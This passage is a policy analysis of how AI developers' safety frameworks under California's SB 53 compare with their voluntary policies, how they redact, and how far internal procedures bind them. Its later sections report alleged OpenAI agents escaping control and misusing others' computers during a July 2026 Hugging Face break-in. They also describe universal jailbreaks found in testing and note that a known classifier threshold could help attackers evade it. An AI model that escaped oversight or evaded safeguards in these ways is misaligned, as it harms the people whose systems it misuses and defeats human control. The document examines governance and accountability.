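The frameworks were especially weak at defining how much risk a company would accept. No company scored 25% or more on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check.

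These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. They scored only the published frameworks, so a company with strict internal procedures could score badly, and they checked whether a company had set a threshold, not whether the threshold was sensible. Even so, the results show that companies were not generally writing precise frameworks before California made them binding.

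The adherence duty no longer covers the most specific documents in the study, which came from the two highest-scoring companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. By December, Anthropic had published both its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and its designated framework for SB 53. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was "more comprehensive". They scored OpenAI on its Preparedness Framework, which has since become a voluntary policy too.

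### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its designated framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53.

The voluntary policy in force that day was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic described as "an internal operating procedure" as well as a public commitment. It set out detailed requirements. Anthropic had to consider a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply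 its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 security standard and write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own.

Gallagher claims the compliance framework, by contrast, defines risk tiers but attaches "no binding mitigations" to them. Anthropic's description is compatible with part of this claim. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework lays out a tiered system for evaluating models and "explains our approach to mitigations". On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy "map to required security and deployment mitigations", but says only that the compliance framework "assesses" a list of risks.

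In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic said it expected its security audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and regular tests by well-known experts. Anthropic removed this passage from the policy in February 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, found the nearest counterpart in the July 2026 version of the compliance framework: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." The compliance framework also lists measures such as penetration testing, but not the audit of a sample of controls.

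The binding version is less specific, but Anthropic has more reason to follow it. The older passage described what the company expected its plans to include, in a document it had no duty to follow. The newer one describes an existing practice in a document that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow. The state could seek a penalty if Anthropic stopped testing its security controls altogether, but would have little basis for one in the word "regularly" if Anthropic tested them less thoroughly.

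Gallagher's claim is therefore too strong if it means that the compliance framework commits Anthropic to nothing. It is more defensible to say that reaching a higher tier does not oblige Anthropic to adopt any particular safeguard. One passage about security can't establish that, so it still rests mainly on the Midas Project's reading of the document.

The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy did, but apparently in less depth. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, promising only to keep assessing the risk, and left out persuasion because it thought the capability was not well enough understood. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and, since March 2026, harmful manipulation.

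### What happened when the voluntary policy changed

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, less than ten weeks after publishing the compliance framework. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The new version dropped the fourfold trigger for testing and a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances. The counts are approximate because AI models did much of the classifying and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place.

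If Anthropic had designated version 2.2 under SB 53, the commitment to pause would have been enforceable by the state from January 1 until Anthropic replaced it in February. Anthropic could still have dropped the commitment by publishing the new text with a justification, which it did anyway, so the choice of document made little difference to this change. The choice could have mattered a lot if a model had needed stronger safeguards in January and Anthropic had carried on without them.

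The episode does undercut Anthropic's praise for SB 53 in December, when the company said the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law protects only commitments in a designated framework, and Anthropic had left its best-known commitment in the other document.

Anthropic has kept some thresholds in the two documents aligned. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) records that Anthropic revised the voluntary policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on May 26. It revised the corresponding threshold in the compliance framework on June 8. In July, it took sixteen days to carry over a change to its threshold for automated AI research. These updates are evidence against the idea that Anthropic is keeping its thresholds out of the binding text.

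Readers can't check some of these revisions. On March 2, Anthropic changed the tiers for all four risk categories in the compliance framework, citing its "evolving threat models". Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the document. Without a saved copy, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the March revision made the tiers stricter or looser.

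### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its current designated framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. The framework is designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". It is also the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code.

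The Preparedness Framework was almost certainly OpenAI's designated framework until then. Zhu collected every public version of the companies' frameworks and lists nothing new from OpenAI between version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, and May 2026. If the Preparedness Framework was not the designated one, OpenAI had no framework during months when the law required one. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) did not address this and said only that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

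If this inference is right, the adherence duty covered the Preparedness Framework in February, when critics accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. On May 28, the duty moved to a different text, and OpenAI did not have to delete anything from the Preparedness Framework to make that change.

OpenAI carried its most important capability thresholds into the new document. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The third tier for cyberattacks closely follows the "Critical" threshold that outside experts debated after the July break-in.

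It carried over much less about what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The table compares OpenAI's obligations at the second cyber tier of the designated framework with those at "High" in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Samadi summarizes the reports and approvals that the Preparedness Framework requires.

| | Frontier Governance Framework, tier 2 | Preparedness Framework, "High" |
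|---|---|---|
| Legal status since May 28 | Designated framework, with an adherence duty | Voluntary policy, without one on a plain reading of SB 53 |
| Condition for release | The remaining risk is acceptable, or extra measures "sufficiently minimize" it; the same rule applies at every tier | Safeguards for High models "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Evidence about safeguards | A written justification for accepting the risk | A report that matches routes to severe harm with controls, sets thresholds for how well safeguards must work, and records the evidence |
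| Security during development | The company's general controls, with nothing extra for tier 2 | Security controls suitable for a High model |
| Who approves the release | No named decision-maker; a pointer to the Preparedness Framework for more detail | OpenAI's leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk; a board committee oversees the process |

Both documents rely on the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and neither states a general pass mark. The Preparedness Framework is more demanding because it requires OpenAI to decide how well its safeguards must work and record the evidence. In the earlier example of nine successful attacks against a limit of five, a safeguards report under the Preparedness Framework would have to address that limit. Under the designated framework, OpenAI would have to document why it found the remaining risk acceptable, but it wouldn't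 have to set a limit first.

The documents differ more at the highest tier, where only the Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt development of a Critical model. In the newer designated framework, OpenAI says that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI should not approve a model whose risk is too high, but OpenAI doesn't say that development must stop or what would allow it to resume. When outsiders asked in July whether OpenAI had to halt work on the models that broke into Hugging Face, the explicit promise to halt appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

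The designated framework includes some promises that an investigator could check. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and to publishing a list of changes within 30 days of any material update to the framework. It also states that it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit. These commitments are mostly about paperwork and security. The framework is most general about what OpenAI must do when a model becomes dangerous, which is the question that matters most to critics.

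### Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The two-document arrangement does not seem to have spread to the other large companies. Zhu lists a separate compliance document only for Anthropic and OpenAI. The study doesn't record which document each of the other companies designated under SB 53, or whether each has trained a model large enough to need one. A company with only one framework has no voluntary policy to move detail into, so it can only keep the detail, redact it or remove it.

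Zhu's counts for the most recent revisions show no common direction.

| Company and revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Amazon is missing because Zhu found only one version of its framework, from February 2025, so there is no sign that SB 53 led the company to add or remove anything.

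The clearest loss of detail from a single framework is at xAI. The version it published two days before SB 53 took effect still set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. On June 30, 2026, xAI replaced the limit with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria that include "a margin of security". Zhu found no explanation from xAI for this or any of its other revisions. If the document was xAI's designated framework and the change was material, SB 53 required the company to justify it publicly. Outsiders don't know whether xAI staff still use the 50% limit.

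Microsoft provided rare direct evidence that regulation can lead a company to weaken a commitment. It used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, describing this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had been exceeding the yearly review that California and the EU require, and it chose to drop to that minimum. The change affects how often the company reviews its framework, but not how it tests or restricts a model.

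Meta's revision added more commitments than any other company's in Zhu's study, but it also relaxed what happens when a model reaches the "high" risk threshold. Meta replaced the instruction "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", which requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta disclosed this change in its change log.

In September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Google DeepMind removed several details from its safety framework. One threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Google dropped the number and the dates and referred to "historical rates" instead. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google may have been preparing for the law, but it had also signed the EU Code by then, and it gave no sign that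 either was the reason. In its next revision, with SB 53 in force, Google strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

These counts give every commitment equal weight. xAI strengthened ten commitments in June, but the old version would still have been more useful to an outsider who wanted to know whether a model was too dishonest to release.

### Where the missing detail is now

Much of the detail missing from Anthropic's and OpenAI's designated frameworks is still public, including the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development and Anthropic's rules for external review of its Risk Reports. Readers have lost little because the companies chose to use a separate legal document, but the state is less able to penalize either company for breaking these commitments.

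Other detail exists but is unpublished. Both companies have disclosed enough to identify some of the material.

| Unpublished material | What the company has disclosed about it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Staff use it to decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is, and whom to notify |
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan | It may cover some incidents that OpenAI has to report to the authorities |
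| OpenAI's full Safety and Security Framework for the EU | The designated framework is its public summary |
| Test scores that suggest an OpenAI model has reached a new tier | OpenAI sets them before testing; it says it publishes details of its assessments when it releases a model |
| Anthropic's list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Anthropic has shared it with selected organizations |

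OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan is a good example of an internal procedure that the public text describes only in general terms. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI describes the stages of its response, from detection through investigation to reporting. It says the plan "dictates procedures" for rating an incident's severity, but it does not publish the severity scale or the deadlines for escalating an incident, or say who can order a model shut down. If staff took three days to tell senior managers about an escaped model, a reader of the designated framework would not know whether the staff had broken a rule.

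The plan is weak evidence that SB 53 led developers to move detail into undisclosed documents. No earlier public version is known, so OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn anything. The law may even have made the plan more visible, because OpenAI mentioned the plan in a document it wrote to comply.

Anthropic's confidential list of capabilities is older than SB 53. The company wanted stronger safeguards for any model with those capabilities, and shared the list with bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic kept the list confidential before it had any duty to adhere to its framework, so it evidently had reasons other than avoiding that duty, and an attacker might well find such a list useful.

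The EU's AI Office can read the fuller version of OpenAI's framework, while California gets only the summary. SB 53 requires a framework, not a summary of one, but OpenAI uses the same public document for both jurisdictions. In California, OpenAI must therefore adhere to a document that it also wrote as a summary of the fuller EU version.

Some detail has disappeared from the public frameworks. In an early version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models before release. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says only that it may arrange outside evaluations. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. These practices may continue under internal procedures, or the companies may have ended them. Google may likewise still use a doubling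 of progress as its internal test, or it may no longer have a numerical threshold.

Companies' explanations of their revisions often don't make clear what changed. Zhu examined 392 material changes for which a company had published some explanation. In 30% of cases, the explanation did not mention the change. In another 34%, it mentioned the general topic but not the direction of the change. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write change logs may just be keener to describe what is new.

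### Why the binding documents are less specific

Anthropic and OpenAI created separate documents because of the new laws, and both say so. It is harder to establish why they made those documents more general than their voluntary policies.

OpenAI's explanation is that the laws use different definitions. The Preparedness Framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53 also covers much smaller disasters. A company that designated the Preparedness Framework might therefore leave out risks that SB 53 covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that companies that follow the EU's Code must always consider cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That requirement is why the two companies' designated frameworks have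 nearly identical lists of risks.

The different definitions are a good reason to write another document, but they don't explain its lack of detail. OpenAI still copied its "High" threshold for biological weapons into the new framework almost word for word, and it could have copied the accompanying safeguards too.

Some of the vague wording comes from the EU Code. The Code requires safeguards that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025), and OpenAI writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations". A company that wants one public text for both California and the EU could also reasonably start from the summary the Code asks for.

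But the Code does not require a public text to be this general. It tells companies to outline in their full frameworks the protections needed at each risk tier, so OpenAI's unpublished version probably contains an outline that the company could have included in the summary. Companies could also have followed a sample framework from METR (2025), which is based mainly on the Code and has separate sections on safety measures, security measures and their effectiveness. METR put the sample in the public domain but warned that it might not comply with the Code in every respect.

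Competition better explains why developers loosened their voluntary policies. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another company released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. That September, Google introduced a provision allowing it to consider how much risk its model added beyond what competitors had already released. Both changes came before SB 53 became law. Karnofsky also gave competitive pressure as one of his reasons for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which was never subject to the adherence duty.

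Zhu's figures also suggest that loosening was common before the law. When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or moved it in 78% of cases before January 1, 2026, and in 72% afterward. If legal risk had been the main reason for weakening frameworks, the share should have risen. However, the comparison covers only a few companies and misses OpenAI's most important change. OpenAI made the Frontier Governance Framework its designated framework without changing the Preparedness Framework's wording, so Zhu's method had no weakened commitment to count.

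Legal caution remains the most natural explanation for what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make binding. Each had a more detailed public policy but designated a more general one as binding. OpenAI also put its legal department in charge of updates to the new framework, although that is normal for a compliance document. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a "public commitment" but called version 3.0 "our voluntary framework". No public statement or leaked document shows that either company left out a particular safeguard to avoid a penalty, so this explanation remains an inference about motive.

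New York's RAISE Act will provide a better test when its "in detail" requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI already publicly describes what it does when a model reaches High or Critical, and it could easily copy that description into its designated framework. If it doesn't, different definitions and the EU's request for a summary will be less convincing explanations for the missing detail than they are now.

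## How much of the withheld detail needs to be secret

SB 53 lets a developer redact its framework only where necessary for a reason the law lists. The two reasons most relevant to testing and safeguards are trade secrets and security. Both can justify hiding test questions and parts of a safeguard, but they rarely justify hiding a pass mark, an escalation step or the name of the committee that approves a release.

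### What counts as a trade secret

The definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* requires a trade secret to have actual or potential "independent economic value" because neither the public nor people who could profit from it generally know it. Its owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Justia's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4402. "Trade Secret" Defined* (2007), lists secrecy as a separate element.

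A trade secret's value has to come from other people not knowing it. A company that misses its own pass mark may avoid a penalty by hiding the mark, but a rival could not use it to build a better product, so that benefit probably doesn't make the pass mark a trade secret.

Reasonable efforts to keep a document secret can include limiting which employees see it and making outsiders sign confidentiality agreements. A company can usually show a secret to a reviewer under such an agreement without losing the secret's legal protection. In version 3.1 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic expected sharing to endanger that protection only in uncommon cases.

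If one developer publishes a technique, other developers can no longer call that technique secret. Their own pass marks and approval procedures may still be secret, but they will struggle to argue that publishing them would be ruinous when a competitor already publishes its own.

### Five kinds of detail

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. Experts have to write them, and a rival could avoid that expense by copying them. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, because a model that has seen the answers in training may score well without having the ability being tested. Questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. But a company can describe a test without publishing its questions. xAI named the honesty test it used, and Anthropic has described an autonomy benchmark as a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

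Keeping pass marks secret is much harder to defend. xAI published its 50% limit on lying, and Anthropic publishes numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.1, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, which it explains as fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of its models by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by about 81.

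Publishing a number can still be uncomfortable for a company. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. Rivals learned that Anthropic had been late, but they learned nothing they could use in a product.

Some numbers need protection. Classifiers score a user's prompt or a model's answer and block it if the score is above a certain threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold might find it easier to word a request that stayed just below it.

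Safeguard designs fall in between. In the same October 2024 post, Anthropic outlined four planned layers of protection against misuse: controls on who gets access, classifiers that filter conversations as they happen, slower, more thorough monitoring, and rapid repairs after someone finds a jailbreak. It suggested that a small model could scan content using little compute and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Its security plans included requiring more than one person to authorize access to model weights, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

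Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and said it had withheld sensitive security details. The post therefore shows only that a developer can publish the outline of a safeguard. The classifier's code and training data could be valuable to a rival, and knowing which weights are fake could help an intruder.

The best comparison for escalation steps is between OpenAI's unpublished incident response plan and the procedures Anthropic publishes for its Risk Reports. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must approve it too. Anthropic also gives itself 30 days to publish a discussion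 of any internal model that it decides poses significant new risks.

These are planned decisions, not emergencies, so they don't prove that OpenAI could safely publish its whole plan. An intruder might benefit from knowing which alerts staff leave until morning. But a rule requiring staff to tell senior managers about an escaped model within 24 hours would be of little use to an intruder or a rival.

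Companies have the least reason to keep decision-makers' titles secret. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish theirs, and Google could hardly call its three internal councils secret, since it used to name them. There is more reason to withhold the name of an employee who controls access to model weights, because criminals could target that person. SB 53 doesn't list privacy as a ground for redaction, but a company could rely on cybersecurity or on a separate privacy law. Readers rarely need the name, since a job title is enough to check whether the right official approved a release.

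### What Anthropic has redacted

The best evidence of what developers redact comes from Anthropic, because METR has compared the public and private versions of the company's risk reports. Anthropic says it redacts sensitive details, such as those about its training methods and the organizations it works with. It also lists a model's architecture, cost and size among the confidential information that outside reviewers are not allowed to disclose.

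The redactions METR has described mostly fit this account, although METR disputed one of Anthropic's labels. Details of Anthropic's training and research are closer to an ordinary trade secret than a pass mark would be, because a rival could profit from them.

METR's comparisons cover risk reports, not the frameworks that companies designate under SB 53, and counting redactions in those frameworks would miss anything the companies left out without marking it. Evidence about how often companies exaggerate their need for secrecy has to come from industries with a longer record.

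### Chemical makers

In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and it can claim that parts of the notice are confidential. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that about 95% of these notices contained at least one such claim. EPA lacked the staff to challenge many claims. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

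That is strong evidence that some companies claimed more secrecy than they could defend. It doesn't show how many did, because EPA picked claims it already doubted, mainly ones covering health and safety studies of chemicals in use.

The secrecy also hindered state officials, because the law stopped EPA from sharing confidential information with them. When Illinois regulators saw some of it in a special study, they found toxicity data that helped them plan for emergencies, and they identified companies that might have broken state environmental rules.

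Since Congress changed the system in 2016, EPA has had to review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on sale, and a representative sample of at least a quarter of most other claims. By June 2019, EPA had approved 523 cases and denied 5, according to National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. EPA's figures from January 2021 show 882 approvals and 602 denials. By April 2025, EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* showed 10,693 decisions, and at least part of the claim had failed in 39% of them.

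The EPA figures show that many claims fail when an agency has to examine them, including claims that nobody had singled out as suspicious. But 39% is not the share of companies that exaggerated. The jump in denials between 2019 and 2021 probably reflects how EPA chose or handled cases, since companies are unlikely to have become so much less honest in that time. EPA may also deny a genuine secret because a company failed to justify it properly.

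GAO also recommended that confidentiality claims lapse unless companies renewed them. Industry representatives accepted this in principle, provided companies had a considerable period, such as five years, before they had to renew. SB 53 sets no expiry date for redactions, so a company could discard the full text after the five years it must keep it, while the public copy stayed redacted.

Chemical makers' secrecy claims are about commercial harm, so how often they fail is a poor guide to whether an AI developer is right that a detail would help attackers. Their failure rate is more relevant when a developer calls a safety procedure a trade secret. Even then, an AI developer's claim to secrecy over a pass mark should be weaker than a typical chemical maker's claim, because a chemical's identity is often the valuable part of the product, while a pass mark is not part of the product.

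### Fracking fluids

In fracking, oil and gas companies force fluid into rock to release the fuel inside. Many states require the companies to list the chemicals in the fluid on FracFocus, an online registry, but they can withhold ingredients as trade secrets.

*Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analyzed 96,449 forms that companies submitted between March 2011 and April 2015. Companies withheld more after 2013, and differences between state laws seemed to have no effect. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reported a withholding rate of 16.5% on forms from 2013 onward, compared with 11% in an earlier EPA analysis.

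Fracking companies seemed to have disclosed more when the registry was voluntary than after states made reporting compulsory, according to Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*. Konschnik had expected the opposite. The pattern resembles the worry about SB 53, but a simpler explanation may be that the companies that volunteered early were the more open ones.

Konschnik and Dayalu thought a different form would help. On a traditional form, a company lists each product in the fluid with its ingredients, which could help a rival copy the product. Under the "systems approach", the company lists all the products in one place and all the ingredients in another, so a rival can't easily tell which belong together. The rate of withholding on these forms was about a quarter of the rate on traditional forms.

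FracFocus made the new format the default in 2016. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) examined 108,137 forms to see whether the format had worked, measuring the share that left out at least one ingredient.

| Period | Traditional forms | Systems forms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, when companies had to choose the new format | 91% | 56% |
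| July to September 2016, just after it became the default | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The advantage disappeared in less than three years. The early results probably reflected the few companies that chose the new format more than the format itself. Trickey and colleagues also found no sign that states or companies that used the format more withheld less.

An AI developer could similarly publish its pass marks and keep its test questions private. Experience with fracking suggests that a safer way to disclose won't achieve much if companies can still withhold information and nobody checks their reasons. Konschnik and Dayalu found that few companies met state reporting deadlines unless the state signaled that it would enforce them.

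These studies measured how often companies withheld ingredients, not whether the ingredients were really trade secrets. Competitors disagreed about the danger of disclosing them. Baker Hughes, a large supplier of fracking fluids, publicized a plan to disclose more through the systems approach. Its competitor Halliburton took "strong exception" to a task force's view that the approach carried very little risk, Trellis reported. Halliburton may have been exaggerating, or it may have had more valuable formulas to lose. Similarly, the openness at Anthropic that critics cite does not prove that OpenAI could safely publish the same material.

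Underhill and colleagues (2024) found that the quantity of chemicals withheld as trade secrets grew from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. That quantity would also rise if companies used more fluid.

### Contracts in securities filings

Public companies in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company may redact a term, such as a price, only if the term is not material to investors and disclosing it would probably harm the company competitively.

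Until 2019, a company had to persuade SEC staff before it could redact anything. In the 2018 fiscal year, the SEC handled 1,239 requests and granted 1,188. This high rate doesn't show whether the requests were sound or the review was useful, because companies may have asked for less knowing that staff would check. But the quality of the checking is open to question. *SEC Confidential Treatment Orders*, a study of these decisions, found that the competitive cost of disclosure generally did not predict whether a company got everything it asked for. Companies with poor financial reporting had better odds, even though the SEC examined them more closely.

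The process was also expensive. One commenter told the SEC that legal fees alone had ranged from about $35,000 to more than $200,000 per request. In April 2019, the SEC stopped requiring advance approval. Companies still have to mark each redaction with brackets, and staff can demand the full text, ask for a justification and tell the company to restore what it removed. In a dissent titled *Statement on Final Rules Implementing FAST Act*, SEC commissioner Jackson (2019) predicted that companies would "feel more free to redact as they wish".

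Early evidence supported that prediction. Redactions became 23% more frequent after the change, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), which describes research by Thompson, Urcan and Yoon. Their paper, *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022), found that share prices took longer to reflect new information after a company filed a redacted contract than after it filed a complete one, and that the company's insiders traded more. Both results suggest that companies were hiding terms investors would have wanted to see, even when the SEC approved redactions in advance.

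The increase may have been smaller than it first appeared. Alferov (2026), in *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and found smaller rises in both redaction and insider trading. Alferov also found no further increase after the SEC revised its redaction rules again in 2021. Ending prior approval probably led to some extra redaction, but not a large amount.

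In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bao, Kim and Su used bets against a company's shares as a sign that its managers privately had bad news. Companies made more redaction requests after such bets rose, and those requests tended to precede poor results. Requests made when there was little sign of bad news tended to precede good results, as one would expect if the companies were protecting real secrets.

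Griffin, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Survival of the most secretive*, studied companies that spend heavily on research, which are a closer match for AI developers. When another company in their industry went bankrupt, these companies redacted more, and most of what they hid was proprietary. Those that redacted more later innovated more and faced less financial distress. An AI developer's redactions could likewise protect valuable research, but a developer with worrying test results would have the motive that Bao, Kim and Su describe.

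### How AI differs

The SEC's rule is stricter than SB 53 in that it forbids companies from redacting terms that matter to investors, however sensitive those terms are. Under SB 53, a developer may redact even the passage that readers most need to judge a model's risk, as long as the redaction is necessary for one of the permitted reasons.

The industries also differ in what companies must write down. A chemical notice, an ingredient list and a signed contract must all contain particular facts, so withholding a fact usually leaves a gap that an agency can see and ask about. An AI framework doesn't have to include any particular facts, so a review like EPA's would miss anything the developer left out.

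EPA has had to deal with tens of thousands of cases, and the SEC received more than a thousand requests a year. Redactions in AI frameworks would be easier to review because only a few companies are large enough to have to publish a framework under SB 53. A small team in California could examine every redaction if the law gave it access to the full texts.

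## Whether internal procedures bind the company

Under SB 53, a company can often break an internal rule without breaking the law. An unpublished document can still matter legally if the designated framework refers to it, the company makes a false public statement about it, or an investigator or employee brings it to the authorities. Defenders of keeping detail inside the company assume that the internal rules are precise and that staff follow them.

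### When a framework refers to an unpublished plan

In its designated framework, OpenAI writes that possible safety incidents are "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate according to the procedures" in its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it does not publish. Suppose the plan gives staff 24 hours to tell senior managers about an escaped model, and they take three days. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have broken SB 53.

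The state could argue that OpenAI must comply with its framework, that the framework commits it to following the plan's procedures when handling incidents, and that staff did not follow them. Courts often treat a document that a contract clearly refers to as part of the contract, and the state could ask a court to read a framework the same way. It could add that OpenAI relied on the plan to meet SB 53's requirement to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents. A company that relies on a plan to meet a disclosure requirement should not be free to ignore that plan afterward.

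OpenAI could reply that "as appropriate" leaves room for judgment, and that the sentence describes a system without promising that staff will meet every deadline. It could also note that SB 53 requires a company to publish the framework it must follow. If the plan were part of the framework, OpenAI would have had to publish it, mark and justify any redactions, and announce every material change within 30 days. Courts also tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, so that people can know in advance what the law punishes.

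OpenAI has the better argument if staff missed a single deadline, but the state does if they disregarded the plan altogether, because the published sentence would then describe a process that did not exist. It is less clear which side has the better argument if staff routinely miss a deadline, and no court is known to have ruled on such a case.

OpenAI's reference to its Preparedness Framework is easier to check but weaker. The designated framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" about who approves a release. Anyone can read that appendix, so enforcing it would not surprise the company. But referring readers to a document for more detail is a looser commitment than promising to act "according to" it.

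Some reporting deadlines apply whatever the internal plan contains. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and OpenAI says its plan covers a broader range. The deadlines run from discovery, so a company that is slow to notice an incident can report it later.

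### False statements about internal practice

A company takes on more legal risk once it talks publicly about an internal procedure. Suppose it announces that staff monitor every test of a dangerous model, but its records show that they often switched the monitoring off. The announcement could violate the truthfulness duty even if the framework never required monitoring.

California makes a similar allegation in its suit over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. These allegations are unproven. If the case goes forward, OpenAI's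 internal rules and logs will be important evidence of whether its assurances were true, even if the rules had no legal force.

A ban on false statements is less useful when a company says little about its standards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a public report on a coding model, summarizes an internal Safeguards Report and says it leaves out details that could help attackers. The card also says the internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the safeguards were good enough. That statement would be false if the internal report did not exist, but it could still be true if the report were weak.

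The card also reports that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get past a safeguard) and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI wrote that its own testers' jailbreaks "are not blocking", citing their nature and the other layers of protection. It did not say how many jailbreaks, or what kind, would have blocked the release, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model stayed within an internal limit or OpenAI had none.

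### Subpoenas

Investigators can demand a staff manual even if the company has never mentioned it in public. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says the subpoena was meant to compel more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. California sued about seven weeks later.

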